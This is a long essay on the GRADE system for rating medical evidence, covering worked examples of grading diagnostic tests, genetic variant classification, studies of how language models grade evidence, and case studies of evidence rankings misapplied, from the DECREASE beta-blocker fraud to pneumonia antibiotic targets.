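By the 2020s, GRADE's methods were spread across two decades of articles. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) describes this guidance as out of date and poorly organised. Guyatt and colleagues published Core GRADE, a replacement for most purposes, as seven articles in the BMJ. Colunga-Lozano and Wang list Core GRADE's innovations, including flowcharts for each decision and an emphasis on certainty as a continuum.

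Core GRADE covers only comparisons of one treatment with another, according to Clarity Research's *Core GRADE Frequently Asked Questions*. Grading the evidence on a diagnostic test such as D-dimer still requires the 2020 GRADE articles on test accuracy and the newer advice on imprecision in *GRADE guidance 37* (Mustafa, El Mikati and colleagues, 2024).

### Certainty and strength of recommendation

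A guideline panel using GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence and the strength of its recommendation separately. A recommendation is strong or weak depending on how confident the panel is that following it would do more good than harm for nearly all patients. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) is devoted to how panels move from the first rating to the second.

Huntington's disease shows why panels need to rate both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of a recommendation. The genetic test is extremely accurate, but the disease has no cure. Some people at risk want to know so that they can plan their lives, and others would rather not know. Schünemann and colleagues expect that a panel might not recommend testing outright, because the decision depends so much on what each person values. A panel can also make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence,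 for instance if a disease is usually fatal and the only promising treatment is harmless.

Test accuracy is also a surrogate for patients' health, much as extra heartbeats were a surrogate for deaths before CAST. Even high-certainty evidence that a test is accurate will therefore usually give a panel only low or very low certainty that using the test helps patients, unless the panel also examines evidence about what happens after the result.

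### Grading a test for tuberculous meningitis

Xpert is an automated test that detects the genetic material of the tuberculosis bacterium. A Cochrane review by Kohli and colleagues assessed how accurately it detects tuberculous meningitis in spinal fluid, with laboratory culture as the reference standard. Across 29 studies, its sensitivity was 71% (95% interval 61% to 80%) and its specificity 98% (97% to 99%). Schünemann and colleagues use the review as a worked example of grading evidence. All the studies had an appropriate cross-sectional design, so their rating of the evidence started at high.

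| Reason to rate down | What the reviewers found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Four studies treated the samples in a way that may have affected the culture | No change |
| Indirectness | Three studies included only inpatients at specialist hospitals | No change |
| Inconsistency | Sensitivity ranged from 33% to 100%, partly because some laboratories concentrated the fluid and others didn't | No change |
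| Imprecision | 433 patients had the disease and 3,341 did not | Sensitivity down one level |
| Publication bias | The studies were small and the test is a commercial product, but wide enquiries found no unpublished studies | No change |

The evidence is therefore of moderate certainty for sensitivity and high certainty for specificity. Some of these decisions could have been different, and Schünemann and colleagues themselves call the judgement about inconsistency debatable.

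The ratings are less helpful to a doctor who wants a likelihood ratio. The positive likelihood ratio is 0.71 / 0.02 = 35.5, which raises a 10% probability of the disease to 80%. Varying the sensitivity across its interval moves the probability after a positive result only between 77% and 82%. Varying the specificity moves it between 72% and 89%, because a specificity of 97% means three times as many false positives as one of 99%. Most of the uncertainty about a positive result therefore comes from the specificity, which the reviewers graded high. That grade was reasonable for their purpose, which was to judge how many patients per 1,000 the test would misclassify. But a program that attached "high certainty" to the specificity and then divided by one minus that specificity would make the ratio look more certain than it is.

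The same article grades the evidence on skin prick tests for cow's milk allergy as low certainty. Most of the 23 studies enrolled highly selected patients, and none reported that the people reading one test were unaware of the other's result. The sensitivity of 67% and specificity of 74% give a positive likelihood ratio of only 2.6. A doctor therefore has reason not to rely on a positive result, both because the estimates are uncertain and because the ratio is low.

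### How well raters agree

In 2013, Reem Mustafa and colleagues tested whether people using GRADE reach the same ratings. They asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, the students' reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 and the working group's from 0.27 to 0.72. GRADE made the ratings much more consistent, though the raters still often differed.

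Some of the disagreement begins with individual studies. *Core GRADE 4* notes that reviewers agree poorly when they use RoB 2, the Cochrane Collaboration's current tool for judging bias in trials. Teams also set different cut-offs for classing a study as high risk. Guyatt and colleagues cite three reviews that set the cut-off at one, two and three serious faults. They consider one or two reasonable and any more questionable, and they doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number.

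GRADE's developers don't intend it to be applied mechanically. One reviewer's single tiny trial had received a rating that seemed too high. Clarity Research replied that ratings should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts", and that if the rating and the intuition disagree, the reviewer has applied GRADE incorrectly. It then went through the reasons for rating down to find some that would justify "very low". In another answer, it says that whether to rate down once or twice for imprecision depends on how far the other reasons have already lowered the rating, so a programmer can't implement GRADE as five independent checks and a subtraction.

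### Whether a grade should change a number

If the illustrative patient has a finding with a likelihood ratio of 20, the probability of a clot rises from 20% to 83%. If that ratio comes from one weak study, a cautious doctor might halve its logarithm, which lowers the ratio to √20, or about 4.5, and the probability to 53%. GRADE has no rule requiring this discount or any other. A rating of "low" means that the true value may be substantially different from the estimate, but it gives no probability, size or direction for the difference.

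A doctor willing to put numbers on these doubts can calculate how much to discount a study's result. Suppose the study reported that the finding occurs in 80% of people with a clot and 4% of people without one, a likelihood ratio of 20. The doctor suspects that the study compared severe cases with healthy volunteers, and that the true figure for people without a clot might be 40%, which would reduce the ratio to 2. She can then estimate the chance that her patient would have the finding without a clot by averaging 4% and 40%, weighted by how likely she thinks each figure is.

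| Chance that the true figure is 40% | Average frequency without a clot | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 20 | 83% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 10.5 | 72% |
| 25% | 13% | 6.2 | 61% |
| 50% | 22% | 3.6 | 48% |

Even a 10% chance of serious error nearly halves the ratio. Halving the ratio's logarithm is equivalent to assuming about a 39% chance of such error.

The discount also assumes that weak studies exaggerate a test's accuracy. They often do, but Boschetti and colleagues found lower sensitivity in laboratory studies with doubtful patient selection. Discounting is also not always the cautious choice. Halving the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a negative D-dimer changes the ratio from 0.125 to 0.35, which raises the patient's probability of disease after a negative result from 3% to 8%. Under the illustrative thresholds, the patient would then have a scan.

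The discount often doesn't change what the doctor does. At both 53% and 83%, the patient is above the illustrative test-treatment threshold of 47.5% and should be treated without a scan. If the starting probability were 10%, the results would be 33% with the discount and 69% without it, and the doctor would have to decide how far she trusted the study.

### Genetic variants: a field that turned grades into odds

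A laboratory that reads a patient's genes often finds a rare variant and must decide whether it causes disease. In 2015, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published guidelines for making this decision. They graded each kind of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, and listed the combinations needed to classify a variant as "pathogenic" or "likely pathogenic".

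Tavtigian and colleagues (2018) showed that these rules behave almost like Bayes' rule. They gave very strong evidence odds of 350 and made the odds for each lower grade the square root of the odds for the grade above, which gives about 18.7 for strong, 4.33 for moderate and 2.08 for supporting evidence. These odds work exactly like likelihood ratios.

| Grade | Odds | Probability after one such item, from 10% |
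|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 19% |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 32% |
| Strong | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 350 | 97% |

Tavtigian and colleagues assumed that 10% of the variants in question are harmful before anyone looks at the evidence, which is odds of one to nine. One strong and one moderate item of evidence multiply those odds by 18.7 × 4.33 = 81, giving odds of nine to one, or a probability of 90%, which is their cut-off for "likely pathogenic". Most of the guidelines' combinations fitted the scheme. Two strong items did not, because the guidelines called such a variant pathogenic, but its probability under the scheme is only 97.5%, below the 99% that Tavtigian and colleagues required.

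The value of 350 came from fitting the experts' rules, not from counting variants, so the scheme showed that the rules were nearly consistent but not that they were right. Later work compared the grades with data. Brnich and colleagues (2019) described how a laboratory can calculate the odds for an experiment on a gene's function by running it on variants already known to be harmful or harmless. Without a detailed statistical analysis, the laboratory needs at least 11 such variants before the result can count as moderate evidence.

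Pejaver and colleagues (2022) did the same for 13 computer programs that predict whether a variant is harmful. The 2015 guidelines had allowed such predictions to count only as supporting evidence, but they found that several programs' most extreme scores deserved a grade of strong. They also estimated that only 4.4% of the relevant variants were harmful, not 10%. From that starting probability, Tavtigian's odds for one strong and one moderate item give a 79% probability of harm. To bring the combination back to 90%, Pejaver and colleagues raised the odds to 33.5 for strong evidence and 5.8 for moderate. The odds attached to a grade therefore depend on the starting probability its designers assumed, although an ordinary likelihood ratio should not depend on it.

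In genetics, "strong" describes how far an item of evidence shifts the probability, whereas GRADE's ratings describe certainty, so these odds can't simply be attached to them. Geneticists lower an item's grade when the experiment behind it is poorly validated, and a drop from strong to moderate halves the logarithm of the odds, just like the discount above. They can check whether that is reasonable because they ask the same question about thousands of variants and know the answer for many of them. The same check for diagnostic tests would require a large set of early accuracy estimates, with their grades, and later, better estimates to compare them with.

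### How language models grade evidence

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including medical models and models trained to reason. The models had to state the evidence grade, from high to very low, of each of 3,093 one-sentence medical claims. Separately, Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations for some claims and checked whether it could recover the grades of others.

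In the median model, the classifiers graded 47% of the claims correctly. The models' own answers were right 22% of the time, and random guessing would score 25%. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt did not improve the models' answers. Without examples, six models gave no usable grades because they either gave almost every claim the same grade or did not follow the format.

Those percentages make the classifiers look better than they are. Nearly half the test claims (1,501 of 3,093) had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%. Rank correlations are a fairer comparison. The classifiers' scores correlated with the true grades at about 0.34, while the models' stated grades had a correlation of about zero, so the models' activations contained some information about the grades that their answers lacked.

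However, this did not reflect a deep understanding of evidence. A classifier that saw only the words and letter sequences in each claim did better than any trained on activations, and adding the activations to it made it worse. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the classifiers on two grading systems and tested them on a third, they did no better than chance.

The grades are also a problem. Of the 20,611 graded claims in the full collection, 19,870 came from a database that scores trials automatically for risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh divided those scores into three bands and labelled them moderate, low and very low, but they aren't GRADE ratings. A sentence reporting one trial's result also rarely shows how well researchers ran the trial, so an expert shown only that sentence might have done badly too.

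Models do much better when they can look up the evidence. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) contains 65 questions about treatments, written from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open models answered each question three times, working as agents that searched two databases of medical literature and read abstracts. They then reported the effect size, its GRADE certainty and the harms, and cited their sources. Another language model scored the answers against a list of criteria for each question.

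The average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1, and the agents failed the criterion for the certainty rating in only 2% to 4% of runs. That criterion was lenient because it accepted a rating one level too high or too low. Answering "moderate" every time would have satisfied it for 55 of the 65 questions. The agents also found the Cochrane review in 83% to 87% of runs, so they could usually copy its rating.

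The agents had more trouble putting the rating into words. The wording of the result did not match the certainty of the evidence in 19% to 33% of runs, depending on the agent, and 78% of the mismatched answers were too strong. A typical one called the evidence low-certainty and then stated flatly that the treatment "makes little or no difference". Mismatches were most common for low-certainty evidence, occurring in 48% of runs. Even among answers from agents that had read the review, 18% overstated its conclusion. A second scoring model from a different family gave almost the same rate of mismatches, but no physician had yet checked the criteria or the scores.

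Gumus also ran 40 of the questions with the reviews hidden and the search limited to studies available when the reviewers did their own search. Average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57, partly because some agents kept searching until they ran out of turns, which left 43 of the 160 runs without an answer. Doubling the turn limit on a subset of questions raised the scores of two agents by about 0.29, but they remained well below their scores with the reviews available. Among the 17 failed answers that Gumus had coded by cause, ten gave a certainty lower than the review's and only two claimed too much. The agents that understated the certainty had mostly given accurate reports of the studies they found, but did not have enough of the evidence to justify the reviewers' higher rating.

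## What goes wrong when evidence rankings are applied mechanically

GRADE's developers expect raters to use judgement, but doctors, officials and programs often keep only the ranking and apply it as a rule. The resulting rules usually give sensible answers, which makes their mistakes harder to notice.

### When nobody has run a trial

One such rule is to assume that a treatment doesn't work until a randomised trial shows that it does. Smith and Pell (2003) mocked this rule in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* by searching the medical literature for randomised trials of parachutes. They found none, and suggested that the most radical advocates of EBM volunteer for one with a placebo group.

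The absence of trials has a likelihood ratio, like any other finding. It counts against a treatment only if trials are more likely to exist for treatments that work than for those that don't. The opposite is true for parachutes, because nobody runs trials of something that so obviously works.

Defenders of EBM reply that GRADE can handle this case. Falling from an aircraft without a parachute is almost always fatal, while parachutists die in about one jump in 100,000. An effect that large can raise the rating of observational evidence by two levels, from low to high. They add that very few medical treatments have effects this large. By 2016, 35 articles had cited Smith and Pell to argue that a medical practice was like a parachute. Researchers had completed, started or planned trials of 22 of these practices. Six proved beneficial, five did not, and five had mixed results, while the remaining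 trials had stopped early or were still running. Where the benefit was measurable, doctors had to treat between three and nine people for one to benefit, which is good for a medical treatment but a much smaller effect than a parachute's.

Fifteen years later, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018) reported such a trial. Of the 92 passengers approached, 23 agreed to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack, and nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury. But they jumped an average of 0.6 metres from parked aircraft, while the people who didn't enrol were flying at an average of 9,146 metres. Clinical trials can go wrong in the same way if the patients with most to gain refuse to take part. Someone who looked only at the study design would conclude that parachutes don't prevent death or major injury, whereas GRADE would lower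 the rating for indirectness.

COVID-19 produced a serious version of the problem. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact that the disease was not airborne, and it did not advise the general public to wear masks until June. But that March, one person with symptoms went to a choir practice in Washington State, and 52 of the other 60 singers became ill. Droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two can't easily explain this, although the singers also shared snacks and moved chairs together.

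A review funded by the WHO later declined to draw firm conclusions about airborne spread because researchers had not grown the virus from enough air samples. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and colleagues answered in 2021 that nobody had ever grown measles or tuberculosis from room air either, though both are airborne. Failing to grow the virus was therefore weak evidence against airborne spread, since researchers would probably have failed even if it did spread through the air.

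The mask trials were easy to misread too. In a Danish trial, 42 of 2,392 people advised to wear masks became infected (1.8%), compared with 53 of 2,470 others (2.1%). The confidence interval extended from a 46% reduction to a 23% increase, so the result was consistent with the measure being very useful or slightly harmful. In a trial in Bangladesh with about 340,000 adults, a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% of people and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. A Cochrane review in 2023 pooled six trials of masks in the community and found a relative risk of 1.01 for confirmed infection, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.42. Many commentators concluded that masks don't work, but Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called this misleading and described the results as inconclusive.

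The sceptics also had a reasonable point. Laboratory tests show how well a mask filters air, but not whether asking people to wear one reduces infections, and the effect in Bangladesh was modest. But wanting to find out whether a policy works is different from claiming that it doesn't. People who confuse the two usually say "there is no evidence that" without giving a confidence interval or explaining which studies could have found the effect.

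### When design counts for more than conduct

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure, so doctors hoped that starting them before an operation would prevent heart attacks. The main support came from the DECREASE trials, led by the Dutch researcher Don Poldermans. The first, published in 1999, randomly assigned 112 patients having major surgery on their blood vessels to receive the drug or not. *Assessment and Management of Ischaemic Heart Disease in Non-Cardiac Surgery* reports that 3.4% of the patients on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 34% of the others. The investigators stopped the trial early because the benefit looked so large.

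A randomised trial with a tenfold effect ranks near the top of any evidence hierarchy, and official bodies acted on it. In 2001, AHRQ rated beta-blockers before surgery as the second-best safety practice against surgical deaths, according to *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*. European guidelines also recommended them.

In 2011 Poldermans's university dismissed him. Its investigators concluded that the data of one DECREASE trial were fictitious. In another, the committee that supposedly judged the outcomes had never existed, and in a third they found no record forms for the 101 patients. They did not examine the 1999 trial because their remit covered only the previous ten years.

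Without the DECREASE trials, nine trials with 10,529 patients remained. Within about a month, 162 of the 5,264 patients who started a beta-blocker had died, compared with 129 of the 5,265 who didn't start one. The estimated increase in the risk of death was 27%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 60%. The two DECREASE trials that measured deaths had shown a 58% reduction.

The drugs did prevent heart attacks. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications* cites one heart attack prevented for every 72 patients treated, but one death caused for every 214 and one stroke for every 352. Per 1,000 patients, that is about 14 fewer heart attacks, five more deaths and three more strokes. Judging the drugs by heart attacks alone would have repeated the mistake that CAST exposed, which was to judge drugs by how well they suppressed extra heartbeats.

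Some details are still in dispute. One large trial, POISE, dominates the nine, and some cardiologists think it used too high a dose too soon before surgery. *Beta-Blocker Use in Patients Undergoing Non-Cardiac Surgery*, a more recent meta-analysis, reports a relative risk of death of 0.62, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.01, but its studies' results varied widely. The 2014 American guidelines took a narrower position. According to *Effect of Perioperative β-Blockers on Pulmonary Complications*, they recommend that patients who already take beta-blockers continue, and that nobody start them on the day of surgery.

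EBM's ranking never required anyone to trust a bad trial, and a 2008 meta-analysis had already rated the first DECREASE trial as having a high risk of bias, but the guidelines kept their recommendations for years afterwards. Checklists for bias also rely mostly on what a paper reports, and someone who invents patients can just as easily invent perfect randomisation. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to it. He found false data in 44% of the trials for which he had a spreadsheet of the individual patients, but in only 2% of those for which he had just the manuscript. He tended to ask for spreadsheets when he had doubts, so 44% is not the general rate of false data, but the gap suggests that a reader of the published paper would miss most false data.

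Readers therefore have to look beyond a trial's own report for reasons to suspect fabrication. The DECREASE results came from a single research group, showed an effect several times larger than that of most heart drugs, and conflicted with the results of all other groups' trials.

### When low certainty becomes a reason to refuse treatment

People often take a rating of "low" or "very low" certainty to mean that the treatment doesn't work. The best-known dispute about this concerns medical treatment for young people with gender dysphoria, who are distressed because their gender does not match their sex.

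The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), an American group that doubts the safety and benefits of puberty blockers, hormones and mastectomy for young people, commissioned reviews of these treatments in people under 26 from a team at McMaster that included Gordon Guyatt. The reviews mostly found evidence of low or very low certainty. On hormones, Miroshnychenko, Ibrahim and colleagues wrote that they "cannot exclude the possibility of benefit or harm".

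American officials and campaigners cited the team's work in support of restrictions on gender-affirming care. In August 2025 Guyatt and four colleagues responded with a public statement, which gidmk quotes at length in *A Fight Over Evidence-Based Medicine And Gender Affirming Care*. They called it "unconscionable" to forbid such care on the basis of low-certainty evidence. They argued that many ordinary treatments rest on similar evidence, and that patients' own values should count for more when the evidence is weak. Mother Jones cites an analysis in which only 10.6% of the treatment recommendations in American paediatric guidelines had the highest-quality evidence behind them.

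The statement drew strong objections. Steven Montante, a surgeon who co-wrote the reviews but did not sign the statement, told Ryan (2025), a journalist critical of it, that researchers should keep some detachment from how others use their work. Ryan reports that activists had heavily pressured the McMaster team. He also recalls that in 2023 Guyatt answered "Of course not" when asked whether anyone should call these treatments medically necessary on low-quality evidence. The 2025 statement used the phrase "medically necessary". In a comment on gidmk's article, Jacques Robert, an emeritus professor of medicine in Bordeaux, accepted that low-certainty care isn't necessarily bad care. But he doubted that adolescents are well placed to exercise the autonomy the statement relies on, particularly when the treatment may make them dependent on drugs for life.

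The American government's position also rests on more than low certainty. HHS, the US health department, holds that the evidence does not support the claim that the benefits outweigh the risks. According to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS publishes systemic review undercutting gender-affirming care, criticizing medical associations*, the department's review puts much of its weight on potential harms. If the benefits are unknown and some harms are likely, a doctor can reasonably decline to treat without claiming that the treatment has no benefit.

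The dispute therefore involves a question about evidence and a question about values. Guyatt is right about the evidence. In Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, low certainty widens the range of plausible values for the benefit B, but it doesn't set B to zero. The values question is how to act when B could be large, small or nil and the patient is 15. The answer depends partly on how much an adolescent's autonomy should count, which a rating of the evidence can't determine. GRADE permits a weak recommendation that leaves the choice to patients and doctors, which is close to what Guyatt wants. It also permits a recommendation to use a treatment only in research, which is close to what many critics want. In *Interventions for Transgender and Gender-Expansive Youth*, Dopp, Peipert and colleagues (2024) rated the certainty as low or very low for every outcome and pointed to GRADE's framework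 for weighing that against other considerations.

Readers can check whether a person who cites a low rating applies the same standard to the alternative. gidmk argues that no studies have tested whether psychological therapy alone helps these patients. Critics answer that therapy has fewer risks, which is a legitimate argument, but it depends on the harms of each option and not on the rating.

### When an average result meets an unusual patient

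Guidelines usually turn the average result of a set of trials into advice for everyone with the disease. In 2005 Cynthia Boyd and colleagues tested what this does to a patient with several diseases by following the American guideline for each disease of a hypothetical 79-year-old woman. She had chronic lung disease, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis, high blood pressure and osteoarthritis, all of moderate severity.

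She would need to take 12 medicines, costing her $406 a month, in 19 doses at five times of day, and follow a complicated programme of diet, exercise and monitoring. Some of the treatments work against each other. For example, anti-inflammatory painkillers for arthritis can raise blood pressure, and some blood pressure drugs raise blood sugar. Twelve drugs make 66 pairs, and trials have tested few such combinations in people like her. Most of the guidelines that Boyd and colleagues examined did not cover how to apply their advice to older patients with several diseases.

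The average can mislead even without interactions. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of a stroke by a quarter and causes serious bleeding in 1% of patients. In a trial where 10% of untreated patients have a stroke, the drug prevents 2.5 strokes per 100 people, and the benefit exceeds the harm. For a patient whose risk is 2%, it prevents 0.5 per 100, so she is more likely to have a serious bleed than to avoid a stroke. A patient at 30% risk would gain much more than the average. (These figures are invented.)

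Sackett and colleagues had already answered this objection in 1996 by making clinicians responsible for deciding whether research applies to the patient. Reviewers using GRADE make the same judgment for a group of patients when they assess indirectness. Neither helps much if a clinic's software issues five separate reminders for the same patient, each correct for its own disease. Doctors should be suspicious of a recommendation when the trials would have excluded their patient, when several guidelines apply at once, or when the patient may not live long enough to benefit.

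Boyd and colleagues were particularly worried about plans to pay doctors according to how closely they followed guidelines, because a doctor who sensibly left out four of the woman's medicines would appear to be giving poor care.

### When evidence becomes a target

Pneumonia patients need antibiotics promptly. A 2004 study of 13,771 older American patients found that 11.6% of those given their first dose within four hours of reaching hospital died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those who waited longer. If the delay caused the whole difference, treating 91 patients within four hours would save one life. But this was an observational study, and patients whose pneumonia is hard to recognise, such as frail people who are confused and have no fever, wait longer and may die more often for reasons other than the delay.

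American regulators nevertheless made the four-hour limit a measure of hospital quality. Manreet Kanwar and colleagues compared patients admitted to one hospital with suspected pneumonia before and after the limit fell from eight hours to four.

| | Eight-hour target (199 patients) | Four-hour target (319 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| Admitted as pneumonia with a normal chest X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
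| Pneumonia confirmed as the final diagnosis | 75.9% | 58.9% |

For every 100 patients admitted, 12 more had antibiotics on time and 17 more turned out not to have pneumonia. Other things may have changed at the hospital between the two periods, but the incentive would produce this pattern. The target in effect rewarded premature closure, because a doctor who waited for an X-ray risked missing the deadline, while nobody penalised a doctor who gave antibiotics to a patient with heart failure.

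Defenders of EBM can fairly say that this misused their methods. GRADE would have initially rated the evidence low, and it treats only strong recommendations as suitable for measuring performance. Regulators relaxed the limit to six hours in 2007 and later dropped the measure. Similarly, American quality programmes adopted beta-blockers before surgery as a measure after the first DECREASE trial, according to *Quantity Over Quality*.

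A measure that counts an action only among patients who already have the diagnosis can improve while diagnosis gets worse, so anyone using it also needs to track how many of those diagnoses turn out to be right.

### Philosophers' objections to the ranking itself

In each of these cases, a defender of the ranking can blame the person who misapplied it, but several philosophers argue that the ranking itself is at fault. John Worrall attacked the special status of randomisation in a series of papers from 2002.

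1. Randomised trials deserve their place at the top only if randomisation balances every other factor that affects the outcome, known and unknown.
2. In any one trial, randomisation makes a serious imbalance in a given factor unlikely, but there are indefinitely many factors.
3. Some factor is therefore probably out of balance in every trial.
4. Researchers can balance the known factors deliberately, without randomising.
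5. Randomisation therefore gives no unique guarantee, and a carefully controlled study without it can be as good.

The third step is correct. With 20 independent factors, each with a 5% chance of serious imbalance, the chance that at least one is seriously imbalanced is 64%. Statisticians such as Stephen Senn reject the first step. A trial doesn't need every factor to balance, because their effects partly cancel out and the confidence interval already allows for the remaining chance imbalance. The interval doesn't allow for doctors steering healthier patients towards a new drug, which randomisation prevents.

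Worrall's main example is a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. Doctors believed it had raised survival from about 20% to 80%, but researchers still ran randomised trials. In the British trial, 54 of the 92 babies assigned to ordinary care died, compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to the machine. The doctors were right that the machine worked. But 41% of the babies in ordinary care survived, about twice the earlier estimate, so the comparison with past patients probably exaggerated the benefit, although the babies in the trial may also have been less ill.

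Nancy Cartwright accepts that a good trial shows what happened to its participants, and asks what follows for anyone else.

1. A well-run trial shows that the treatment caused the outcome in some of the people in it.
2. A treatment works only in combination with other conditions, which Cartwright calls support factors.
3. The trial doesn't reveal what those factors are or how common they are elsewhere.
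4. "It worked there" therefore doesn't imply "it will work here" without further evidence that the trial can't supply.

Suppose a drug helps 10% of the people who have a certain enzyme and nobody else. If 60% of a trial's participants have the enzyme, the drug helps 6% of them. In a town where 10% of people have it, the drug would help 1% of residents. Trialists reply that relative effects are often similar in different groups of patients, so a doctor can assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Cartwright's argument shows that the doctor is making an assumption, but it doesn't show that the assumption is usually false.

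Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that the rankings leave out a whole kind of evidence.

1. To establish that a treatment causes an outcome, researchers normally need to show both that the two go together and that some mechanism connects them.
2. An association without a mechanism may be due to bias or chance.
3. A mechanism without an association may be cancelled by another mechanism, as happened with the drugs in CAST.
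4. Evidence hierarchies put studies of mechanisms at the bottom or omit them.
5. Hierarchies therefore ignore part of what is needed to establish causes.

Williamson and others developed this into a programme called EBM+, which assesses laboratory and other studies of mechanisms alongside clinical ones. The airborne spread of COVID-19 supports this approach, because physicists' knowledge of how small particles travel was relevant well before any trial. The usual counterexample is Ignaz Semmelweis, who had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime in 1847. Deaths from childbed fever fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June, but many colleagues rejected his explanation, partly because it fitted no mechanism they accepted. Requiring a known mechanism would have led to more deaths. Russo and Williamson require only evidence that some mechanism exists, which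 a large enough association can provide, but this weaker requirement gives reviewers less guidance.

In a 2014 article asking whether EBM was "a movement in crisis", Greenhalgh, Howick and Maskrey argued that companies had learned to use the "evidence-based" label for their own products, that many statistically significant benefits were too small to matter to patients, and that rules and computer prompts had begun to replace discussion with the patient. They also criticized the volume of guidance, citing a hospital that had admitted 18 patients with 44 diagnoses in 24 hours. The relevant national guidelines ran to 3,679 pages, which would take about 122 hours to read. They wanted to reform EBM rather than abandon it, and much of what they asked for was already in Sackett's definition.

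### Whether GRADE already answers the critics

GRADE's defenders say that most of these objections apply to older hierarchies, since reviewers who use GRADE treat study design only as a starting point and consider whether the studies' patients resemble the patients in question. This meets much of what Worrall and Cartwright ask for, but it addresses Russo and Williamson's point less well, because reviewers use knowledge of mechanisms mainly to judge whether a result from one group of patients applies to another.

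This reply has its own problems, because reviewers who rely on judgement often disagree, as the 2013 test of GRADE raters showed. Raters can also use judgement to justify a view they already held, which Clarity Research's advice on the tiny trial came close to recommending. Critics can ask what the ranking adds if the conclusion depends mainly on judgement.

Ranking evidence adds a default and a written record to expert judgement. Cardiologists used expert judgement when they gave encainide to heart attack survivors. Under a rule that ranked reasoning from mechanism below trials, the default would have been to wait for trial results. The default protects patients when experts are confident and wrong, and the written reasons let other people check why a panel departed from it. A program that copies only the default gives other people no reasons to check.

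### Which of these failures appear in software

The clearest documented failure in language models is that they often don't recognise retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn because of fraud or serious errors. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models, without internet access, on the titles and abstracts of 161 widely publicised papers. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 as retracted, Gemma 3 recognised 25 and DeepSeek R1 recognised 19. All three missed the same 125. When a model did recognise a retraction, it usually gave the wrong reason for it.

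The three models together gave 28 false alarms in about 48,800 answers on ordinary papers. Their combined sensitivity was about 15% and their specificity was above 99.9%. The positive likelihood ratio is about 260, so a warning from one of these models deserves attention. The negative ratio is 0.85, so the absence of a warning barely lowers the odds that a paper has been retracted. A QUADAS reviewer would object that the estimate compares famous retracted papers with ordinary articles from a different source. The prompt also asked for an answer "from its title and abstract", and many replies show that the models only looked there for a retraction notice.

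Models could not make up for this by spotting the errors themselves. When Thelwall prompted them to check published papers for clear mistakes in their methods, they flagged 58% to nearly 100% of the papers, depending on the model and the journal.

Missing a retraction matters most when the model then uses the paper. In 2025 Thelwall and colleagues asked a small version of ChatGPT to assess 217 papers that were retracted or under serious doubt, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers cited the retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. These results show what happens when a system doesn't check a paper's status, but not how often current products fail to check, because both models are now old and a system with internet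 access can look the status up.

The evidence that models give one retrieved study too much weight is less direct. Wan, Wallace and Klein found in 2024 that models faced with conflicting web pages mostly followed the page that best matched the question and largely ignored signs of quality such as scientific references. In 2025 Polzak and colleagues gave 24 models the studies behind 100 systematic reviews and compared the models' conclusions with the reviewers'. All 24 were less sceptical of low-quality findings than the human experts. Neither study isolates the case where a system finds one weak trial and overlooks ten better ones.

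Models sometimes claim that an intervention has no effect when the evidence is only weak, as some of Gumus's agents did. Commentators misread the mask trials in the same way.

Med Evidence Bench, described in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can apply evidence to individual patients. The researchers wrote 1,536 items at three levels and traced each medical claim in the marking scheme to a passage in a guideline or similar source. A model's score is the share of available points it earns, and an answer with a dangerous error earns no points.

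| Level | Items | What the model receives | Range for ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question that names the guideline | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardised scenarios | 852 | A short case, a clear question and the facts needed | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | A full laboratory report, with the problem left unstated | 0.182–0.447 |

On the real-world scenarios, the models did well at picking out the important results, averaging 0.770. They averaged 0.392 on calculations such as risk scores, 0.366 on applying a rule to the patient, 0.165 on matching the case to the right evidence, and 0.160 on recommending what to do next.

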